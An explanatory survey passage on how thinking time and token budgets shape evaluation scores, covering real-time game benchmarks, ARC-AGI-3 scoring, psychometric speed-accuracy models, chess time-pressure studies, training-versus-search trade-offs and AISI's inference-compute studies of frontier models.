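Counting tokens instead of seconds makes the results independent of hardware. Wen and colleagues checked the method by timing DeepSeek's models, and found that time rose almost exactly in proportion to tokens, at about 0.047 seconds each. They then ran the games by the clock, with one step every six minutes. Even at that pace, the planning agent still scored only 0.04 in Snake. Models have become faster since then, but "real time" in these games was very slow by human standards.

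*Realtime-Bench* (2026) also uses a token clock, because a test in real seconds partly measures the servers that a model runs on. But a token clock hides real differences in speed. Two models that write the same number of tokens use the same amount of game time, even if one takes ten times as long. Wen and colleagues also warn against using their games to compare models, because models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

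A faster model does not always perform better under time pressure. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang et al., 2025) compared different sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 in the fighting game *Street Fighter* and in a simulation of high-speed share trading. In the fighting game, a model with 3 billion parameters that answered in 195 milliseconds did best, ahead of both larger, slower models and a smaller one that answered in 142 milliseconds. The game can carry out only about five actions a second, so answering in less than 200 milliseconds brings no further benefit.

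The largest model in the trading simulation, with 14 billion parameters and a response time of 713 milliseconds, did best, earning 26.5% in a day. A model half its size lost 3.3% at 619 milliseconds and 12.9% at 394. Kang and colleagues conclude that faster responses don't help when the decisions are poor. But they sped up the smaller model by making its arithmetic less precise, which can also make its decisions worse. They used one day's prices for two companies, and they chose the rule that gave faster traders better prices, so the value of speed in this test depends partly on that choice.

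### Separating wrong answers from late ones

*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) offers a way to measure the harm from slowness directly. It studies software that asks a model for a decision and applies the latest answer until a newer one arrives. In one scenario, a call centre has to stop recording while a customer reads out card details. A model may correctly decide to pause the recorder but answer after the recorder has already captured the card number.

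Their measure is the share of time during which the decision being applied is correct. Suppose that over *T* seconds there are *K* periods, each with its own correct decision, and that every answer arrives *L* seconds late. If each period lasts longer than *L*, a model that always answers correctly will be right for a share of the time equal to

*O* = 1 − *K* × *L* / *T*

With 12 periods in two minutes and answers that arrive 2.5 seconds late, *O* is 75%. For a model that makes mistakes, the result is roughly *O* multiplied by its accuracy without a clock, so a model with 80% accuracy would have the correct decision in place about 60% of the time.

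Lin and Wang tested three OpenAI models at a low reasoning setting, along with Jev, a commercial model that specialises in decisions. They varied the time between updates from half a second to eight seconds and averaged the results.

| Model | Typical response time | Accuracy without a clock | Share of time correct | Share of time lost to outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.35 s | 99.9% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
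| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.13 s | 95.8% | 52.1% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.44 s | 89.9% | 45.5% | 43.0% |
| Jev | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% | 3.7% |

Astra made almost no mistakes but was too late about half the time, while Jev was rarely late but often wrong. Jev did better on average, but the ranking depends on how quickly the situation changes. With eight seconds between updates, Astra had the correct decision in place 87.5% of the time and Jev 61.6%. The gap between timed and untimed scores therefore depends on the pace of the task as much as on the model, so evaluators need to report the pace with the score.

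The best system that Lin and Wang tested, in which a fast model answered first and Astra corrected it, was right only 69.5% of the time. The scenarios were synthetic, and the models' decisions did not affect what happened next, so a late answer could not make later decisions harder.

Late decisions affect driving in *DrivingBench* (2026), in which language models drive a real Toyota Corolla. While the model thinks, the car keeps moving until its last command expires. Astra typically took 4.9 seconds to give a new driving command, and Anthropic's Fable took 22.2. The car usually travelled about four metres between the last camera image Astra saw and the moment it accepted Astra's command. Fable drove in short bursts and let the car stop in between, which gave it time to think but made steering harder. The wheel took about 4 seconds to complete most of a turn when the car was stationary, compared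 with 1.9 seconds when it was rolling.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

Some tests avoid the speed problem by using environments that change only when the player acts. The best known is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers made the games turn-based to test reasoning rather than reflexes. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions they need.

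Only moves that affect the game count as actions. A model can reason for as long as it likes between them. For each level, the number of actions a model takes, *a*, is compared with a human baseline, *h*, which is the middle result among first-time players who finished the level. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula in the official scoring program:

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

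An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with level 1 given a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels and a model finishes three of them:

| Level | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
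| 4 | 40 | Unfinished | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | Unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 3.03 and the weights to 15, so the model scores 20.2% for the game. Another rule caps the game score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15, or 40%. This stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others.

Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps a quarter of the credit. The foundation normally stops a model on a level once it has used five times the human number of actions, when completing the level would earn at most 4% of the credit.

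When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, at 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Many smaller models remained close to zero, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%.

Leading models now also need fewer actions than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

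Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software that passes a model its observations and carries out its actions. Astra scored at most 62.7% with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning from turn to turn. The rules of the games and the method of counting actions were the same, so the difference came from how much of its earlier thinking Astra could use.

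Counting actions measures how much experience of a new environment a player needs to succeed. This comes closer to strategic competence than a score that rewards fast reactions, and it prevents a model from winning by trying everything. But a model can still simulate many possibilities internally before it moves. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote programs to simulate the games and search for solutions, and none of that work counted as actions.

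The computation can be expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The foundation therefore publishes the cost of each run alongside its score.

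## Thinking time in chess and in human testing

Psychologists tried to separate speed from judgement in people long before anyone had to do it for AI systems. People who hurry make more mistakes, and they can usually make fewer by slowing down. In *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, Heitz (2014) reports this pattern in insects, rodents and primates, and calls it a seemingly inescapable property of choice.

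The trade-off between speed and accuracy makes scores hard to compare. Suppose one student answers 80% of questions correctly at 30 seconds each, and another answers 90% correctly at a minute each. The slower student may know more, or may only have taken more care.

In human testing, a pure speed test consists of tasks so easy that almost anyone would eventually get them right, such as crossing out every *e* on a page, and the score is how many each person finishes before time runs out. A pure power test has questions of varying difficulty and gives everyone enough time to try them all, so the score depends on which ones a person can solve. ARC-AGI-3 resembles a power test in that it doesn't limit how long a model can think between moves. Most exams are a mixture, with hard questions and a time limit that affects some people more than others.

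### Separate numbers for speed and ability

Computerised exams record how long each answer takes as well as whether it is correct. Van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, proposed a way to use both records, and a journal published the model in 2007. It gives each person an ability, θ, and a separate speed, τ. The chance of a correct answer is

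P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × Φ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the chance of guessing the answer, and *a* is how sharply the question distinguishes between people of different ability. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The time taken, *T*, follows a separate equation:

ln *T* = β − τ + random variation

where β is how much time the question tends to require.

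On a question with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.2, someone with θ = 0 and τ = 0 has a 60% chance of answering correctly and typically takes a minute. An abler but slower person, with θ = 1 and τ = −0.69, has an 87% chance and typically takes two minutes.

Some earlier models put the speed-accuracy trade-off into the equation for a correct answer, so working faster automatically lowered a person's chance of success. Van der Linden objected that this confuses changes within one person with differences between people. Each person loses accuracy by speeding up, but the fastest people in a group may also be the most accurate. His model therefore estimates the correlation between ability (θ) and speed (τ) from the data, and this correlation can be positive, negative or zero.

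Raw response times can be misleading when people answer different questions. Van der Linden describes an exam that gave harder questions to people who were doing well. Ability and speed were uncorrelated, but abler people spent more time on the exam because harder questions usually took longer. An evaluator who compares the average response times of two AI systems could wrongly conclude that one is slower if it attempts harder tasks.

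The model's key assumption is that each person keeps one pace throughout the test. At a fixed pace a person also has a fixed accuracy, so the equations don't need to include the trade-off between speed and accuracy. But θ then measures ability only at the pace the person chose. De Boeck and Jeon, in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, therefore call θ and τ "effective" ability and speed. The same person would get a higher θ and a lower τ by concentrating more on accuracy.

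Later models relax the assumption that a person works at a constant speed. *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (Mutak, 2024) describes one by Fox and Marianti that lets speed change during the test, which helps with people who rush at the end. It still can't show how someone would have done with twice as long. That requires testing the same people under different time limits.

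### The same players at different speeds

Chess players who enter both slow and fast tournaments are tested with different amounts of thinking time. In classical chess each player usually has at least two hours for a game, while in blitz chess each has about three to ten minutes. Fast games leave little time to search through possible moves and replies, so players have to rely more on recognising familiar patterns.

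Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, compared blitz results with players' overall ratings in three samples of blitz tournaments. Blitz results accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in ratings (correlations of 0.8 to 0.9), although players had less than 5% of the normal time. Burns took this as evidence that much of the difference in skill between players comes from fast processes such as recognition.

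But a high correlation shows only that players finish in nearly the same order at both speeds. If blitz weakened everyone equally, the correlation would be perfect no matter how much thinking time mattered. Players who are good at recognising patterns may also be good at searching, because both improve with practice.

In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas analysed games from an online chess server and from world championship matches. In both, differences in rating predicted the winner less well as time limits became tighter. This fits Burns's finding that blitz tends to narrow the differences between players.

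Burns found that the equalising effect of blitz weakened as skill increased, which would be expected if experts depend less on slow search. By contrast, van Harreveld and colleagues concluded that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

### How much worse fast moves are

Other researchers used chess programs to count errors directly. These programs evaluate a position in pawns, so a move that loses one pawn's worth of advantage has an error of 1.0. Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared classical games between top grandmasters with rapid games between the same players, taken from six years of a tournament in Monaco. In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026), Vidulich and Tsang compared 104 pairs of classical and blitz games by 20 grandmasters, with the same two opponents in each pair.

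| Study | Average time per move | Measure of error | Slow games | Fast games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chabris and Hearst | About 3 minutes, or under 30 seconds | Blunders of 1.5 pawns or more, per 1,000 moves | 5.02 | 6.85 |
| Vidulich and Tsang | 3 minutes, or 7.5 seconds | Average loss per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Chabris and Hearst called the difference "definite and substantial". In his unpublished reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet pointed out that players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5% more blunders. He argued that if search were the key to skill, blunders should have increased more with such a large cut in time. He also noted that nobody could tell whether 36.5% was a large increase without knowing the blunder rates of weaker players.

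In Vidulich and Tsang's data, losers of classical games gave up an average of 0.39 pawns per move, and winners 0.15. The average loss was 0.18 pawns per move higher in blitz than in classical games, a difference about three-quarters as large as the gap between losers and winners. Errors increased for 18 of the 20 grandmasters, and the effect was large by the usual statistical standard (Cohen's *d* of 1.30). Although the players had only a twenty-fourth of the time in blitz, their average loss per move did not quite double.

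Their measure also counts every move that the program rated worse than its own choice, while Chabris and Hearst counted only serious blunders in the Monaco study. Gobet had argued that top players lose games more through many small errors than through a few large ones. If so, the Monaco figures probably understate how much playing fast worsens play.

Garry Kasparov's exhibition matches led to a similar argument. He sometimes played several strong opponents at once, which left him much less time for each game. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that his performance was only slightly lower than in normal tournaments. The drop was from a rating of 2,750 to 2,646. Under the Elo system, a player with a rating advantage of *D* can expect to score

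1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, with a draw worth half a point. Kasparov at his normal strength would therefore have scored about 65% against himself at exhibition strength. Van Harreveld and colleagues doubted that this was "slight", since a player with the lower rating would have been around tenth in the world.

The studies agree that experts perform worse with less time but remain extremely strong even with very little. They disagree mostly about what counts as a large drop in performance. For evaluators, this means a fast test can rank people quite well but gives little information about how good any of them would be with more time.

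### Difficult positions take longer

Comparing moves within the same game can give the impression that thinking longer leads to worse moves. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) compared more than 215,000 moves by professionals with other moves by the same player in the same game. In classical games, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the best move.

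Longer thinking went with worse moves, but almost certainly didn't cause them. Players think longer in hard positions, where they also make more mistakes. The association weakened only a little when Sunde and colleagues adjusted for the complexity of the position and the gap between the best two moves, but they suspect that these measures miss part of what makes a position difficult for a person. Having more time left on the clock went with slightly better moves.

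World champions are good at knowing when they can move quickly. Vidulich and Tsang examined 11 championship matches in which each player had to make 40 moves in 150 minutes. Quick moves were usually more accurate than slow ones, but they were less accurate in the last five moves before the deadline, when players had to hurry. In the next five moves, with new time on their clocks, players slowed down and made far smaller errors.

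Deciding when to think is part of playing well. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, link the time players spend on a move to the value of further thought in that position. A time limit on the whole game lets players use this skill by saving time for the moves that need it, which a rule forcing the same pace on every move would prevent.

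In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), Dziwniel and Lu tried to separate the effect of the clock from the effect of the position. In their sample of online games, people's average error rose from 0.60 pawns per move when they had more than half their time left to 1.36 when they had less than 5%. But positions late in a game also differ from earlier ones, so Dziwniel and Lu trained a neural network to imitate human moves, with the clock as one of its inputs, and then changed the clock while keeping the position the same.

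People with less than 5% of their time left blundered on 11.6% of moves. In the same positions, the network blundered on 11.4% of moves with the real clock times and 9.0% with the clock times of a player under no pressure. By this estimate, time pressure caused about a fifth of the blunders. The network learned from ordinary games rather than from an experiment, so the estimate depends on how well it predicts what the same people would have done with more time.

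In an older study of simple endings, *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) also found that difficulty was the strongest influence. They used 24.6 million positions from amateur games and 880,000 from top tournaments, all with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the perfect result. Features of the position predicted errors much better than the player's rating or the time remaining. However, they studied time only in games that gave each player three minutes, so the comparison can't show how much an hour of thought would have helped.

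### How practice replaces thinking time

Practice can make up for limited thinking time. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot wrote that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Gobet quotes this as evidence that years of study give experts rapid access to what they know.

The Monaco tournament offers a weaker hint of the same thing. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves in the rapid games of 1993–1998 and 5.84 in those of 2002–2007. They think the main reason was that tournaments elsewhere had cut their time limits from 2000 on, so grandmasters had become used to playing faster. But the later players also had higher ratings, and may simply have been better. (The figure for the earlier games is above Chabris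 and Hearst's 6.85 for the same tournaments, probably because a newer chess program found more of the blunders.)

Extra time strengthens a conventional chess engine such as Deep Blue more directly, by letting it look further ahead. A common rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling an engine's thinking time adds 50 to 70 Elo points, with smaller gains once it already searches deeply. With a gain of 60 points, an engine would score about 59% against the same engine given half the time.

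Training can give a program much of this strength without any search during the game. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games. This produced about 15 billion evaluations, each from a search of up to 50 milliseconds. They trained a 270-million-parameter neural network to predict these evaluations from the position alone.

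During a game, the network evaluates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without considering the opponent's replies. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating was only 2,299 against other programs, so the first figure may overstate its strength.

A network that never searches gains nothing from more time, but its human opponents would, as Vidulich and Tsang's grandmasters did. A grandmaster-level result in blitz therefore doesn't show that the network would do as well in classical chess.

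The search had taken place before training ended. Fifteen billion evaluations at 50 milliseconds each come to about 24 years of computing on a single processor. The network learned to approximate the results and could then apply what it had learned to new positions almost instantly.

### The exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the amount of search that extra training can replace. His agents played Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained the agents with AlphaZero, a method DeepMind had developed for chess and other games.

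An AlphaZero agent has a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses the network to explore continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of games. After each round of training, the network can quickly pick some good moves that it previously needed a search to find, and a search using the improved network can find even better ones.

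Jones trained agents with different amounts of computation and then varied how much they could search during play. He found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much inference compute at the same playing strength. For example, these three agents would play about equally well:

| Relative training compute | Relative search compute per move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 225 |
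| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 1 |

The exchange stops when the search is down to a single step and cannot shrink further. The rate comes from one small board game, so it may be quite different for other tasks.

Whether the exchange saves computation overall depends on how much the agent plays. Suppose training costs *C* and each move costs *s*. Ten times the training raises the first cost to 10*C* and lowers the cost of a move to *s*/15. For *N* moves, the totals are equal when

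*C* + *N* × *s* = 10*C* + *N* × *s*/15

which gives *N* × *s* ≈ 9.6*C*. The extra training is worthwhile if the agent would otherwise spend more than about 9.6 times its original training compute on playing. A developer with many users can therefore have good reason to pay for judgement in training instead of buying search again for every move.

Jones also found that an agent with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. He compared this with a contest in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. If one player draws one number and the other draws two, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two draws wins two-thirds of the time. A contest based only on the number of attempts can therefore produce the same win rate, although this doesn't show that Hex agents work this way.

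Because training can substitute for search during a test, a limit on thinking time controls only part of the computation behind a decision. Two agents may search equally little during a test even though one has had a hundred times as much training. The better-trained agent makes better decisions within the limit, so it has more strategic competence as defined here, even if its advantage comes from earlier search.

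## Token budgets

A language model works by writing, so a token budget is its nearest equivalent to a chess clock. But evaluators count tokens in different ways, and the choice of method can change the count for a single attempt more than a hundredfold.

An agent's output consists of reasoning, which it writes for its own use, and visible messages such as commands and answers. Its input consists of the task, the results of its commands and what it has written so far. The harness normally sends this whole history back to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the input over *n* turns adds up to

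1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

or about 5 million tokens after 100 turns and 20 million after 200. Most of this is repetition, and servers usually store their earlier work so that they don't have to process the same text again.

Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, recorded a run in which an agent built a working simulation of an electrical converter. The model wrote 102,000 tokens, about three-quarters of them reasoning. It read nearly 14 million, but the server had already processed 97% of those. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, use a weighted count to reflect the different costs: an output token counts as two, a new input token as one, and a stored input token as a tenth. The converter run comes out very differently under each rule:

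| Rule | Tokens counted |
|---|---|
| Output only | 102,000 |
| Weighted by type | About 2 million |
| All input and output | About 14 million |

Each of these counts also mixes different kinds of work. *Transect* (2026) breaks down the tokens used by agents that wrote research papers. About 2.2 million went on engineering unrelated to the research, such as sorting out permissions, and only about 22,000 on thinking of possible solutions. An agent with a budget of millions of tokens may therefore use very few of them on the hard part of the problem.

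When a model runs out of tokens, some evaluators count the attempt as a failure, and others grade whatever it has produced by then. In some reasoning tests, the software cuts the model off and makes it answer immediately.

### The AI Security Institute's study

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has studied the effects of token budgets much larger than usual. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) uses seven benchmarks and counts all input, output and reasoning tokens.

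| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Carry out jobs on a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Make changes to real software | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench | Respond to difficult health questions | 100 | 10 million |
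| Cyber CTFs | Break into small test systems | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

On the first five benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared three generations of models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The companies released these models between May 2025 and March 2026 and have since replaced them. For the two cybersecurity benchmarks, the researchers reused AISI's earlier results, which cover ten models on the CTFs and five on The Last Ones. Both sets of results include Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026.

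A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attempt eventually exceeds that limit. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier turns and continued. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. To prevent endless loops, a second model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In one, the harness acknowledged each answer without revealing whether it was right. In the other, the harness told the model whether each answer was right and ended the attempt at the first correct one.

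The main result for each model is a curve:

*S*(*t*) = attempts solved within *t* tokens / all attempts

Suppose a model makes five attempts and solves the task in three of them, after 0.4, 2 and 8 million tokens. *S* is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls a graph of *S* against tokens a capability curve. HealthBench gives partial marks, so its curve shows the average of the best marks so far.

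One long run is enough to fill in the whole curve, because the evaluator only has to note when the model reached each solution. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way with a smaller budget, which may not be true if it knows its budget and plans around it.

The curve also can't fall, because an attempt counts as solved if any answer was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the condition without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. A person using the model often wouldn't know which answer to trust, so the curves somewhat overstate how well it would do in everyday use.

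### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared their results with what the same models had achieved by the point where published tests usually stop. The last column below divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, because the increases varied widely.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain, in percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
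|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores appear to improve little only because the benchmark's usual budget is already close to the tested one. According to AISI, raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely improved even with a budget 625 times larger. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems.

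Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. Models couldn't do this on HealthBench, or on Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, telling models whether each answer was right partly made up for this. Submissions after the first raised the solve rate by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. Feedback helped much less on SWE-Bench Pro and had no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

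Learning that an answer is wrong helps, and people working on an open question don't get that feedback. The results with feedback are therefore most relevant to jobs like programming or hacking, where the outcome shows whether an attempt has worked.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, because it solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or because it solves them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

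- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach.
- **Reliability** is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within its reach.

They then estimated how each had changed between the oldest and newest models, for tasks of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Output tokens per solution | Reliability, in points |
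|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | No clear change | +61 |
| Cyber CTFs | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | No clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. The Last Ones is a single task, so it can't be part of this comparison. Efficiency improved on four, but newer models also solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found much the same pattern when they looked only at tasks every model could solve.

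These models all had the same token budget, so the gains are good evidence of greater strategic competence, not merely of longer runs. However, a token can take more computation in one model than in another, so a model that needs fewer tokens doesn't necessarily compute less.

Although newer models did better on average, AISI also reports that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

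If one model's capability curve is higher than another's at every budget, that model is the better decision-maker under any token limit in that range. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget, which a single score can't show. On most benchmarks, newer models started solving tasks at smaller budgets and reached higher scores at the largest ones. Their curves also rose more steeply on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the CTFs, so a test that stops at a small budget understates their advantage over older models.

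### Budgets and the length of cyber tasks

A small token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI measured this effect in cybersecurity for *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, working with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Irregular, which limited turns instead of tokens, saw similar gains. Even with a budget of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

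AISI also estimates a time horizon for each model, defined here as how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the time horizon rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For one other recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Among models from the past year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. Growth 60% faster than that would double them about every 2.9 months.

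The direction of these results is more certain than the numbers. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task tested. Only six tasks take 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

According to the same post, AISI still uses the small budget for its main trend because it keeps new results comparable with old ones, and because without it the best models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. AISI accepts that the small budget understates what the models can do.

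The Last Ones shows more clearly what large token budgets allow. An expert would need roughly 20 hours for the whole attack, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI expects scores to rise further with more tokens. However, the simulated network is small and has no active defenders, and the model starts with access to it.

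### How many tokens a long task needs

To find out how the necessary budget grows with the length of a task, AISI took 78 of its CTFs and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. For each task it plotted the fewest tokens that any agent had needed against the time a skilled person would take. The points roughly followed a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*k*, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0

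An hour-long task needs 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task if *k* = 1, and about 18 times as many if *k* = 0.7. AISI also gives a rough guide of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. These figures rise faster than the power law, so they are useful only as very approximate orders of magnitude.

A token budget 20 times larger raised the best models' horizon only about sevenfold. If running out of tokens were the only reason models failed, the larger budget should have let them complete tasks at least 20 times as long. Some of the shortfall may come from the lack of longer tasks in the test, but the models probably also fail at long tasks for reasons that more tokens can't fix.

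### When more tokens add little

In January 2026, government bodies from several countries jointly published *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues), which tested two unnamed open models, Model E and Model F. The models had budgets of 2.5 and 5 million tokens on two sets of hacking tasks, and both made nearly all their gains before 1 million tokens.

Model E used up its token budget in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, the harder set. Doubling the budget made almost no difference, so these failures don't clearly show that the budget was too small. In more than half of all its attempts, the model at some point repeated nearly the same plan in consecutive steps. Model F gave up more often and reached the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts.

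Newer models make better use of a larger budget on the same tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) limited spending in dollars, which accounts for differences in token prices. When the limit rose from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt, the success rate on Cybench rose from 55.6% to 74.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 76.1% to 86.3% for DeepSeek v4 Flash. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points because it already solved 91.5% of the tasks under the lower limit.

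Kassianik and colleagues also tested defensive work, in which a model searches a company's security records to answer 31 questions about past attacks. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 93.9%, and made 603 tool calls (searches and other commands), while DeepSeek made 4,450. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that success in this work depends more on choosing the right searches than on increasing spending.

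This conclusion may not extend to defensive work in general. The agents could exchange at most 250 messages per attempt, and DeepSeek reached that limit in 14 of its 93 attempts at the higher budget, so more money could not have helped in those attempts. The questions are also old and public. GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points without looking at any records, so it may have learned some of the answers in training.

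Doubling a budget can also have a very large effect when the old limit is just short of what a task requires. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents that had to build a simulation from a written specification succeeded 2% of the time with 115,000 output tokens and 49% of the time with a larger budget. The successful run described at the start of this section used 102,000 tokens, so the smaller limit left very little room for mistakes.

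### Overthinking

More reasoning can also make an answer worse. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave two fairly small open models 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and varied the length of the reasoning from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model was about to finish early, the software added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and it forced the model to answer at the limit.

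| Reasoning tokens | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

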